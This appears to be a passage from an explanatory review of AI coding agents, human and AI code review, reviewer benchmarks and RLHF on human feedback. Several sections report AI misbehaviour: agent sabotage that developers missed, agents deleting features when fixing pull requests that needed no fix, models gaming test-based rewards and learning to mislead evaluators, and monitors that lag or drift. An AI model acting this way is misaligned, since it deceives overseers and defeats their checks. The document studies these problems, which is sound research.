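The percentages do not reflect the growth in volume. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310. The number that received a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to 65, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

The company's merge rate stayed roughly flat, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost reviews may have been catching few defects, which would fit the older findings at Microsoft, or defects may have got through without showing up in these measures. A revert requires someone to notice a fault, and nobody would notice the guessing patch until a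 Spanish customer complained about her invoice, possibly months later. He and his colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they warn that their measures do not cover incidents or maintainability.

The setting was also unusually favourable, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories. In repositories created before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was small and could have been due to chance.

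### Conflicting counts of human review

Other studies differ on whether people are reviewing less. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of the merged pull requests people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of merged agent pull requests on GitHub had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for people's own code.

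*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced it.

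Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a reviewer. A developer who asks an agent for a patch and reads the result can count as the agent's reviewer or as an author checking her own work. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who looked at the code was the developer who had invoked the agent. For 21.5% of human pull requests, only the author looked at it. In their data, agent code gets more independent review than human code if the invoking developer counts as a reviewer, and less if she counts as the author.

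The developer who asked her agent to fix a crash is better treated as the author when the aim is to catch mistakes in the request itself. She will check that the crash is gone, but she may overlook the 3 April case for the same reason she left it out of the request. A colleague who handles the Spanish accounts might notice it.

### Merged code after ninety days

If thin review let in many bad changes, projects might have to revert more of them later. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with 37,623 pull requests from five coding agents and from people, all opened in public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. It looked for signs that the project had reverted each merged change within 90 days.

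| Author | Share of pull requests merged | Merged changes followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 76% | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could explain, and in opposite directions. An average for "AI code" would therefore be of little use to a maintainer deciding about one agent.

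The table is weaker evidence about which agent writes the best code. Users chose the agent and the task, and may have given Codex easier work. The human pull requests came from 810 repositories, while the agents' figures include changes from about 2,000 others, so Codex's low rate may partly reflect the projects it worked in. Kraishan identified reverts from the wording of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This method misses code that was rewritten without the commit message saying so, and it could count the reversal of somebody else's change to the same file. The agents are also more than a year out of date.

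Larger pull requests seem to wait longer for human review. Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines, while no other group's median was above 96. They waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents. Developers who want a prompt review can ask their agents for smaller patches.

### How checks wear down together

Carlucci and colleagues, who include researchers at Oxford and the safety organisation SaferAI, asked how oversight at an AI company could fail even if every part works as designed. They studied a generic company, based on what AI developers have published, whose agents write its internal code. They used methods from aviation and nuclear power to find dangerous interactions between parts.

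Safeguards can weaken together through a process called correlated control drift. For example, one person grants an agent an exception to a permission rule because the rule was holding up work, and another deletes a monitoring rule that has never caught anything. Meanwhile, the review requirements stay the same while the number of pull requests triples. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but they all respond to the same pressure to move faster, and they all weaken oversight. A company may believe that it has four independent safeguards when the same defect could now pass through all of them.

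Monitoring can also come too late to help a reviewer, who may merge a change before the monitor flags the session that produced it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that OpenAI's monitor covers almost all of the company's internal coding sessions, but with a delay of about 30 minutes, and that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty session summaries a week. A new model makes the problem worse because the monitor was tuned to the old model's behavior.

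Nobody has confirmed that any of this happens inside a real company. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public descriptions of how things should run, and a language model suggested some of the patterns. The firm that He and colleagues studied does fit part of the description. Its volume rose, its human reviews thinned, and late in the period it began to approve some changes automatically. This kind of drift should show in a few simple numbers, such as pull requests per reviewer and the number and age of permission exceptions. Carlucci and colleagues want companies to show the detailed figures to an outside auditor.

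### The case for ending mandatory human review

Monperrus, a software researcher in Stockholm, thinks that the overload is a reason to stop requiring human review for most changes. His argument has four premises:

1. Teams review code to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep everyone aware of what is changing, and agents can now do all of this faster and more cheaply.
2. When an agent has written the code, human review gives no real assurance, because people approve whatever looks right and passes the tests.
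3. Human review can't keep up, so the faster agents write, the longer the queue gets and the shallower the reviews become.
4. The defects that a person would still catch after an agent's review are no longer worth the person's time.

He concludes that independent agents should review the code that other agents write. People would step in when a reviewing agent is uncertain or a change crosses a set risk threshold. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code that needs a legally responsible person.

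The third premise has the best support, both from the company's figures and from the 69% of developers who told Wu and colleagues that line-by-line review can't keep pace. But it doesn't determine what a team should do, because a team could also merge less, or have people review fewer changes and review them properly.

The second premise is partly right, but "no real assurance" goes too far. Half the developers in the survey said they sometimes approved agent code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. *Coding With "Enemy"*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports that 94% of participating developers failed to detect sabotage by their coding agent. But in METR's study, maintainers who took the time to look would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that had passed the tests. Human review therefore seems to add a good deal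 of assurance when reviewers have time to read the code.

Monperrus presents no new experiment for the first premise. Much of his evidence is SWE-bench scores, which measure the ability to write fixes, a different skill from reviewing them. He also cites studies of AI reviewers, but most predate current agents. He lists team awareness among the goals of review but gives no separate argument that agents can provide it. To spread knowledge, he proposes that an agent write a summary at each merge. He admits that teams would lose informal conversation and need something like pair programming to replace it.

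The fourth premise is a claim about costs and benefits, but he offers no estimate of the benefit. Let *q* be the chance that a patch still contains a defect after an agent has reviewed it, *h* the chance that a person would catch that defect, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the person's time. Counting defects alone, human review pays when

*q·h·L* > *c*.

Suppose *q* is 2%, *h* is 25% and a review costs $50. If the typical loss *L* is $4,000, the review saves $20 on average, which is less than it costs. If the patch calculates invoice totals and a mistake could cost $100,000, the review saves $500 on average. Better reviewing agents lower *q* but don't change *L*. The calculation therefore supports dropping human review for some changes and keeping it for others, which is close to what Monperrus proposes. The disagreement is mostly about how many changes need human review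 and who can identify them.

### Replies to the case

One objection is that someone has to answer for a harmful change. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 8 of 35 developers of AI agents named unclear responsibility for an agent's actions as a risk. Monperrus replies that ethical scrutiny belongs in the planning of software and in monitoring after release, and that teams can govern an agent's approval like any other automated check. He is right that approving a patch without reading it protects nobody. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% already worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. But responsibility may also change how people work. Some of the programmers whose writing Agarwal and colleagues collected say that reviews improve when a team refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse, because authors then know they will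 be held at fault. If so, people would have less reason to be careful if no one were responsible.

Knowledge of what the software is for is harder to replace. Monperrus accepts that people should review changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen, but such changes are hard to recognise. "parse_date crashes on European dates, please fix it" looks like a routine bug fix that he would leave to agents. The missing requirement, about 3 April, appears nowhere in the request, the code or the tests. A reviewing agent has no particular reason to report uncertainty, and the change wouldn't cross a risk threshold unless somebody had already marked dates on invoices as risky. A person who knows the customers might notice the problem, but so might an agent with access to the customers' countries and past complaints. This objection therefore weakens as companies give agents more of what their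 staff know.

Monperrus responds similarly to concerns about architecture, arguing that reviewers rarely judge a system's long-term design from a single diff and that teams should do that in design documents and separate meetings. This is reasonable for large decisions but helps less with small ones, such as when an agent writes a second date parser because it didn't find the first.

The remaining objection is that models may share blind spots. An agent reviewing a patch may miss the same things as the agent that wrote it if both come from the same model family. Monperrus suggests using several different models and requiring them all to agree. How much this helps depends on how different their mistakes are. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.8%. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from blind spots that all three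 share, at least 10% of defects will get past them all. Human reviewers share blind spots too, though probably not the same ones as the models. Humans are also immune to prompt injection, which Monperrus concedes nobody can fully prevent in AI reviewers.

Shared mistakes can also build up in the codebase. Carlucci and colleagues point out that agents learn a project's norms from its existing code and tests, and that agents now write a growing share of both. If an agent writes a test that records 4 March as the right answer for 03/04/2025, and somebody merges it, a correct fix will then fail the tests. The next reviewer, whether a person or a model, will have a reason to reject that fix.

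## Code review by AI systems

Monperrus would let AI agents approve most changes, so his case depends on how many defects they find and how many they report that don't exist. Several studies from 2026 measure this by giving AI reviewers patches with known defects.

### How an AI reviewer works

An AI code reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change and reports the problems it finds. The simplest kind receives only the change, while a more capable kind is an agent with a copy of the repository.

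Suppose such an agent reviews the patch that guesses the order of day and month. It reads the developer's request and the diff, then looks up the code that calls `parse_date` and finds that the shop stores each customer's country. It suspects that the function needs this information. To check, it runs `parse_date("03/04/2025")` and gets 4 March. It then comments on the line, giving the input, the result, and the reason a Spanish customer would expect 3 April. A reviewer with only the patch might have suspected the same problem, but it couldn't have found out that the country was available.

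AI reviewers read code far more often than they run it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which Claude Opus 5 executed code in 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Some agents also accepted a misleading pull request description without checking it.

Unlike a static analyser, an AI reviewer can compare the code with the request, but it may report different problems on a second run. It also differs from a model that grades answers during training. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) says that a grader can have extra information about the task and can be over-sensitive without doing much harm. A reviewer often has to guess what the developer wanted, and a person has to read whatever it reports.

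### Precision and recall

A code reviewer's precision is the share of its comments that are right, and its recall is the share of the defects in the code that it finds. Suppose a set of pull requests contains 10 defects, and a reviewer posts 20 comments, 6 of which each identify a different defect. Its precision is 30% and its recall is 60%. If it posts only the 5 comments it is surest of, and 4 are right, precision rises to 80% and recall falls to 40%.

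Recall is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody has a complete list of the defects in the code. Precision is easier to measure because a person can check each comment, but people disagree about what counts as right. A comment about a clumsy variable name, for example, may be correct and still waste the reader's time.

### When a comment is worth showing

Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's code reviewer, weigh the expected benefit of a comment against its expected cost. Let *p* be the chance that the comment is right, *S* the cost it saves if so, *V* the cost of checking it, and *F* the further cost of a false alarm, such as an unnecessary change or a developer who ignores the next comment. The developer pays *V* either way, so the comment is worth showing when

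*p·S* > *V* + (1 − *p*)·*F*.

Solving for *p* gives the lowest confidence at which the reviewer should speak up:

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose checking a comment costs $15 of the developer's time and a false alarm costs a further $25. If a wrong invoice date would cost a shop $1,000, the AI reviewer should flag the date when it is more than about 4% sure of the error. For a confusing name that would cost $30 later, it should be at least 73% sure. A typo that would cost $5 is never worth a comment, because checking the comment costs more than fixing the typo saves.

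*S* should include only losses that other checks would not prevent. A review comment saves almost nothing if a unit test will fail on the same defect a minute later.

The formula treats each comment separately, but developers judge a reviewer by all its comments. If the reviewer posted every suspicion with more than a 4% chance of being correct, most comments would be wrong, developers would stop reading them, and *F* would rise for the next comment. *CR-Bench* (2026) describes the same trade-off, based partly on engineers' feedback about commercial reviewers. A cautious reviewer may miss a critical defect, while one that tries to find everything produces noise that slows developers down and discourages them from using it.

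### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI studied this trade-off with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticise code. They wanted to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. They also asked the contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

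The contractors then compared and rated several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT learned through reinforcement learning to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself.

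But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. In another condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. These teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They also wrote more thorough critiques than people working without help.

The answers were short pieces of code with no surrounding repository. The contractors were typical of those OpenAI used, but many did not know the particular libraries, so a project's own maintainers might have done better.

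### OpenAI's reviewer in use

By December 2025, OpenAI was running a trained AI reviewer on every internal pull request. In October, the reviewer had also handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Trębacz and colleagues prioritized precision over recall because developers stop using a slow or noisy tool, and accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more defects. Teams can adjust this balance with written instructions for each project.

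When given only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Access to the whole repository and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms. But irrelevant context can make reviews worse. *AACR-Bench* (2026) found that noise from automatically retrieved code was a significant cause of incorrect comments.

Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The share was 53% on pull requests written by people and 46% on those written entirely by Codex. But this rate is an imperfect measure of whether the comments were right, because someone may accept a wrong comment when complying is quicker than arguing, or put off a correct one when the defect is minor. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about the same work, Trębacz (2025) recalled thinking that a comment on her own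 code was wrong and finding out only after an hour that it was right.

The rate of code changes after review is a worse measure of review quality when an agent makes the changes. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that had nothing wrong with them, with 25 runs per model. Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 80% and deleted the feature in the other 20%. The sample is small, but the results show how a high rate of changes could come from an agent acting on needless review comments.

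The 52.7% figure also excludes every defect the reviewer didn't mention. Trębacz and colleagues report fewer bug fixes after merging, which is better evidence that the reviewer helps, but they don't say how many fewer.

### Benchmarks with known defects

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a benchmark from 1,000 pull requests in 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The reviewing agent could explore the repository but wasn't told that the pull request contained a bug. It ranked its findings by severity, and the researchers checked whether the known bug was among the top five.

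The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Opus 4.6 had found 47.7% five months earlier. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people caught before merging and 64.2% of those they caught only after merging. The second figure is more encouraging because those bugs had got past any human review that took place. On another 800 pull requests from one company's private code, the AI reviewers did much worse, with drops of up to 25.5%. More of those bugs depended on knowledge that wasn't in the diff.

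This benchmark measures recall but not precision, because every pull request contained a bug and the scoring did not penalize a reviewer if its other four comments were wrong.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) measured both how many known defects reviewers found and how many of their comments were useful. On 174 pull requests, the best systems found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, but AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful, so a developer who judged it by its comments alone would think it was a good reviewer.

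Much of the gap between a third and 72% probably comes from differences between the systems tested. Pereira and colleagues used older or smaller models, such as GPT-5.2, and their simplest setup made a single pass over the diff. Their labels may also contribute. Both studies traced each bug to the pull request that last changed the faulty lines, but that change didn't necessarily cause the bug. When Yang and colleagues had a model screen such matches, it rejected 37% of them. Pereira and colleagues filtered their cases in other ways but describe no such screen, so some of the systems they tested may have been penalized for missing a defect that wasn't there.

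*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human reviewers' comments into tests and had a coding agent revise each pull request using the AI reviewer's comments. Reviews from tools including Claude Code and Codex led to passing fixes for only about 40% of the issues. This measure also depends on the coding agent that makes the revisions.

### The reviewer as a gate

A team that lets an AI reviewer approve changes needs to know how often the reviewer accepts wrong changes and rejects correct ones. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models on 90 patches that agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but the paper classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stronger set of tests. The models could read the repository and run code. Each reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which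 control how much work the model does before it answers.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low, medium and high effort | Sound patches rejected | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6%, 6%, 6% | $0.044, $0.095, $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 6%, 9%, 9% | $0.023, $0.027, $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 6%, 20%, 11% | $0.002, $0.004, $0.008 |

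Shen and colleagues report that the stronger tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark. If only patches approved by Opus 5.5 at medium effort were accepted, 9.1% of the accepted patches would still be wrong. This reduction is useful at ten cents a review, but it isn't enough to replace other checks.

The true miss rate may be lower, because some of the stronger tests may be too strict. A model later classified the 55 patches by whether the issue required the tested behaviour. It classified the behaviour as clearly required for only 6 patches and not required for 32. At high effort, Opus accepted 1 of the 6 and 17 of the 32. Six patches are too few to give a reliable rate, and no person checked the classifications. The researchers also corrected 11 of the 90 labels after they had the results, but their conclusions about effort were the same with the original labels.

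Of the 290 AI reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect in their written feedback. A team that uses only the verdict would miss this information. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable if the issue didn't require the behaviour in question, but the developer should decide that.

### Whether models share blind spots

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) objects that a reviewing model shares blind spots with the model that wrote the code if both come from the same family. In the extreme case, the reviewer would catch nothing that the code-writing model had missed.

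The evidence is against this extreme case. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review the drafts without running them. The reviewer returned a final program, which the researchers checked for correctness using hidden tests.

| Author | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
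|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 corrected many of its own mistakes, but when it reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 correct ones and repaired 3. The reviewer's ability therefore seems to matter more than whether it comes from a different company than the model that wrote the code. But a reviewer that returns a whole program gets a second attempt at the problem, so some of the improvement may come from trying again. A false alarm also does less damage in ordinary review, because the author can reject the reviewer's comment.

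A model's bias towards its own code seems to be a smaller problem. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), one of the three models tested, Claude Haiku, clearly preferred its own solutions to another model's. The preference disappeared once the researchers removed differences in surface style, such as documentation.

There is good evidence that models miss many of the same defects. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. Both missed the same 21 patches, or 38%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 24%. However, some patches are harder for any reviewer, and the study included no model from another family for comparison.

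Memory may be one source of shared errors. Opus accepted 71% of wrong patches when the researchers' AI annotators judged that it was relying on its memory of the project's original fix, compared with 46% otherwise. It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but the patches in those cases may also have been harder to judge.

Changing to another company's model doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. According to the summary in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more correlated errors.

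### A different model, a fresh session or a proof

Song tested whether a second model finds errors that the first one misses. The test used 30 pieces of work by Claude, a third of them code, with 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by the same Claude model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

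Song's figures are also uncertain. An automatic matcher compared the findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, and it may have missed correct findings because many of Claude's reviews were in English. Song also reports that he could not check the Claude records against the original outputs.

Any two runs will differ somewhat, even with the same model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) found that reviewers from two model families each reported problems the other missed, but warned against attributing this to the model family. Two runs of one design in the same study scored 15 and 20 out of 24. A team comparing models should first run each one several times.

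The easiest precaution is to have the model review code in a new session. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more lenient towards code and actions from their own earlier turns in a conversation than towards the same material in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had written the material did not by itself cause the leniency. In Song's experiment, a new session improved error detection only slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance. A new session may reduce the leniency, but the model will still miss errors that it doesn't know enough to recognise.

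A team can also require executable proof of each finding, similar to TestJack's witness tests. This should remove most invented bugs, which were CriticGPT's main weakness. Current reviewers often supply such proof. In the study by Shen and colleagues, 216 of the 232 rejections included a reproduction, such as an input and the output it produced. Only one of the 27 rejections of sound patches rested on a defect that didn't occur. Eighteen described a real defect that the project's official fix also has.

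Proof cannot help with a defect the reviewer never suspects. Yang and colleagues raised detection by up to 5.8% by prompting the reviewer to explore more, which cost about 10% more. Using several agents raised detection by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

Running the code doesn't solve the oracle problem either, because the reviewer still has to know how the shop's customers write dates. Yang and colleagues advise teams to give reviewers this kind of project knowledge, especially for private code. For the invoicing program, one line in the standing instructions would be enough: "Read dates in the order used in the customer's country."

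## Human feedback as a measure and a training signal

Someone who knows the shop's customers must supply a rule about date order before an agent can follow it. People supply such knowledge through feedback, which companies use to compare and train coding models.

### Forms of feedback

Feedback on code comes in six common forms:

| Form | Example for the date parser | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
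|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 4 out of 5 for the patch | How satisfied one person is | The reason, and how strict that person is |
| Pairwise choice | Patch A is better than patch B | Which patch the person prefers | Whether either patch is good enough |
| Accept or reject | The maintainer merges the patch | Whether she was willing to use it | How closely she looked |
| Edit | She renames `first` to `month` before merging | What she wanted instead | Her reason, and any fault she didn't notice |
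| Written comment | "Use the customer's country" | The reason, and often a missing requirement | How serious the fault is compared with others |
| Correction during a session | "No, she meant 3 April" | A misunderstanding, while the agent can still fix it | Faults that nobody has noticed yet |

Pairwise choices are popular for training because people who disagree about whether a patch deserves 4 out of 5 may still agree on which of two patches is better. Acceptances are easy to collect in large numbers, since each takes one click, but a tired maintainer may accept a patch she hasn't read. Written comments carry more information, but a person or another model has to interpret them before a training program can use them.

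### From choices to rewards

The usual way to train a model on people's choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. The model writes two patches for the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers repeat this for thousands of requests.
2. They train a second model, the reward model, to score patches so that the ones people picked get higher scores.
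3. The coding model writes new patches, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of patch more likely.

People take part only in the first step, and the reward model then stands in for them. If it gives two patches the scores *a* and *b*, its estimate of the chance that a person would choose the first is

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

Training adjusts the scores until these estimates fit the recorded choices. Suppose 70 of 100 raters wrongly prefer the guessing patch to a sound one because it is shorter. The reward model predicts this split correctly when it scores the guessing patch about 0.85 higher, and reinforcement learning then teaches the agent to write more patches like it.

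A reward from tests depends only on whether the tests pass, so it needs no human raters or second model. It gives no credit for clear names or sensible design, and agents can learn to game it. Tests also take time to run. *Before the Rollout Ends*, a 2026 paper on predicting rewards for coding agents early, calls running tests an important bottleneck in training. Some developers therefore use reward models that score an agent's work without running tests.

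Human feedback is a good measure of code, and a good reward, only if three premises hold:

1. The rater can tell good code from bad in the time available.
2. The judgement covers what matters about the code.
3. The signal stays accurate when training pushes a model to maximise it.

### Judging a program in ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge programs under time pressure. They hired 20 evaluators, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering. After a trial, they removed those who cheated or were careless, leaving 10, all with Python experience.

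Each evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a small language model correctly solved a difficult programming problem. Evaluators could run the program on their own test cases, and they earned more for correct verdicts, up to $9 each. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem.

The evaluators' verdicts were wrong 31.3% of the time, and they accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later measured the same model's accuracy at about 35%. Rejecting every program would therefore have been wrong only about 35% of the time, but it would not have distinguished correct programs from wrong ones.

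The evaluators also tended to make the same mistakes. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the truth. If their mistakes had been unrelated, a correlation of 0.49 with the truth would have meant a correlation of only about 0.24 between evaluators. Their mistakes probably overlapped because they checked programs in similar ways. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. Averaging the verdicts of more such evaluators would not remove the mistakes they share.

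People who know a project better do not always agree either. METR found that maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had already merged. The premise about time is therefore only partly true. Quick verdicts on code are somewhat informative, but they are too unreliable to establish whether a particular program is correct.

### What voters in code arenas reward

A code arena is a website where visitors type a request, receive answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes, using the same formula that turns choices into reward scores.

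*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is an arena that runs the code, because people often misjudge programs they have only read. In one example, two models wrote reasonable-looking code for a photo gallery, but it was obvious once the programs ran that one page worked and looked good while the other fell short. The site shows both results at the same time because voters might otherwise favour whichever model finishes first.

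In five months, the site recorded over 14,000 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses. Zhuo and colleagues based their ranking on 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two turns and some executed code. They sorted the requests into six topics, four of which (websites, games, diagrams and creative coding) involve visual output. The ranking is therefore better evidence about small visual programs than about changes to a large repository.

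Voters do care whether code works. The benchmark *WebCraftBench* (2026) tests web applications as a software tester would, and its automated scores agreed with the human vote on 85.3% of 197 pairs of applications. Agreement was higher when the scores were far apart, with one disagreement among the 50 pairs with the widest gaps. In that case, the voter chose a polished application that crashed during its main task over a plainer one that worked.

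The team that trains Alibaba's Qwen models saw the same bias in its own evaluators. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) reports that the evaluators tended to prefer visually impressive pages even when the pages didn't work properly, and that a checklist for each task reduced the problem. The checklists averaged 26 items and covered function, content, layout and appearance.

Voters also reward more than working code. *SWE-IF* (2025) compared 31 models on tests and on how well they followed instructions that don't concern function. The two measures together predicted human preference substantially better than either did alone. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) separates qualities that can be checked, such as correctness and security, from those with no checkable best answer, such as simplicity and concision. Human choices add most for the second group. They are a poor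 substitute for a security test, because a voter clicking through a web page won't see that it leaks data.

Votes are also better for ranking models than for judging a single program. The Qwen team had AI judges use checklists to score the work of eight models on 671 web tasks. The judges agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, yet they ranked the models in much the same order as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. Errors on individual comparisons can cancel out over thousands of them, but not when a developer is choosing between two patches.

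The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes some arenas that replace the voters with a language model to save money. Zhuo and colleagues tested several models as judges, and most became more reliable when they could see the results of running the code. A judge chosen because it agrees with voters may still favor polished pages, as they do.

### Training on the evaluators' shortcuts

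Wen and colleagues trained their model further to find out what happens when it learns to please such evaluators. Their model had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which was small even in 2024. They had too few human verdicts on code to train a reward model, so they imitated the evaluators with a rule. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the benchmark's two simplest tests and 0 if it didn't. They defined the simplest tests as the ones that programs from the original model passed most often.

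This proxy reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The guessing patch could receive the full reward under such a rule.

The evaluators then judged programs from the original and the trained model on 250 problems, without knowing which model had written each program. They approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the trained model solved hardly any more problems. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both models got wrong, they wrongly accepted 29.6% of the original model's programs and 47.9% of the trained model's.

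Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the trained model's programs. Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, because the evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote. The trained model's programs were also harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branches. They contained fewer of the mistakes evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the original model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but an evaluator saw what was wrong with it just by reading it. The trained model's program passed only 33%, but it was so tangled that the evaluator relied on three tests,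 all of which it passed.

Wen and colleagues also trained a copy of the model with a reward for passing all the benchmark's tests. This copy solved more problems, and false acceptances rose much less. The less thorough reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seems to have caused most of the larger rise in false acceptances.

### Doubts about the experiment

Fluri and colleagues set out to build on this work and found faults in its code. In the programming task, the training program cut off the end of roughly a third of the prompts and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model can't reliably solve a problem it sees only in part, and a tight length limit may encourage dense code that is harder to judge.

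These faults probably don't explain most of the effect on code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the faults did. The critics did not repeat the training on code or the study with human evaluators.

The critique is more damaging to the original paper's second experiment. In that experiment, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The reward model was never given the stories, and the model in training was given too little of most stories to determine the answer. Fluri and colleagues gave both models the full stories and used a newer model, Llama 3.1. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment found almost no improvement. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed near chance,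 but the newer model still didn't learn to earn higher rewards with worse answers.

Wen's team replied that companies without the largest budgets also truncate long inputs during training, and that real raters have no time to check long documents. These are fair reasons to study such conditions. But the original paper presented its set-up as ordinary practice and didn't mention the truncation, so readers couldn't tell how much the results depended on it.

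The programming experiment is also limited because its reward came from two tests, so its results are as much evidence about thin test suites as about human preferences. They are good evidence that people who check a program with a few easy inputs can be fooled when training has fitted the program to easy inputs, but weak evidence of how often this happens with current agents, which are far more capable and learn from many kinds of reward.

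The Qwen team saw a related problem in stronger models, though with AI judges instead of people. When judges scored web pages from their code and screenshots, the model in training learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores without making the pages better. When a judge watched recordings of the pages in use, with buttons clicked and forms filled in, code length stayed stable and the model did better on new tasks.

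### Corrections during a session

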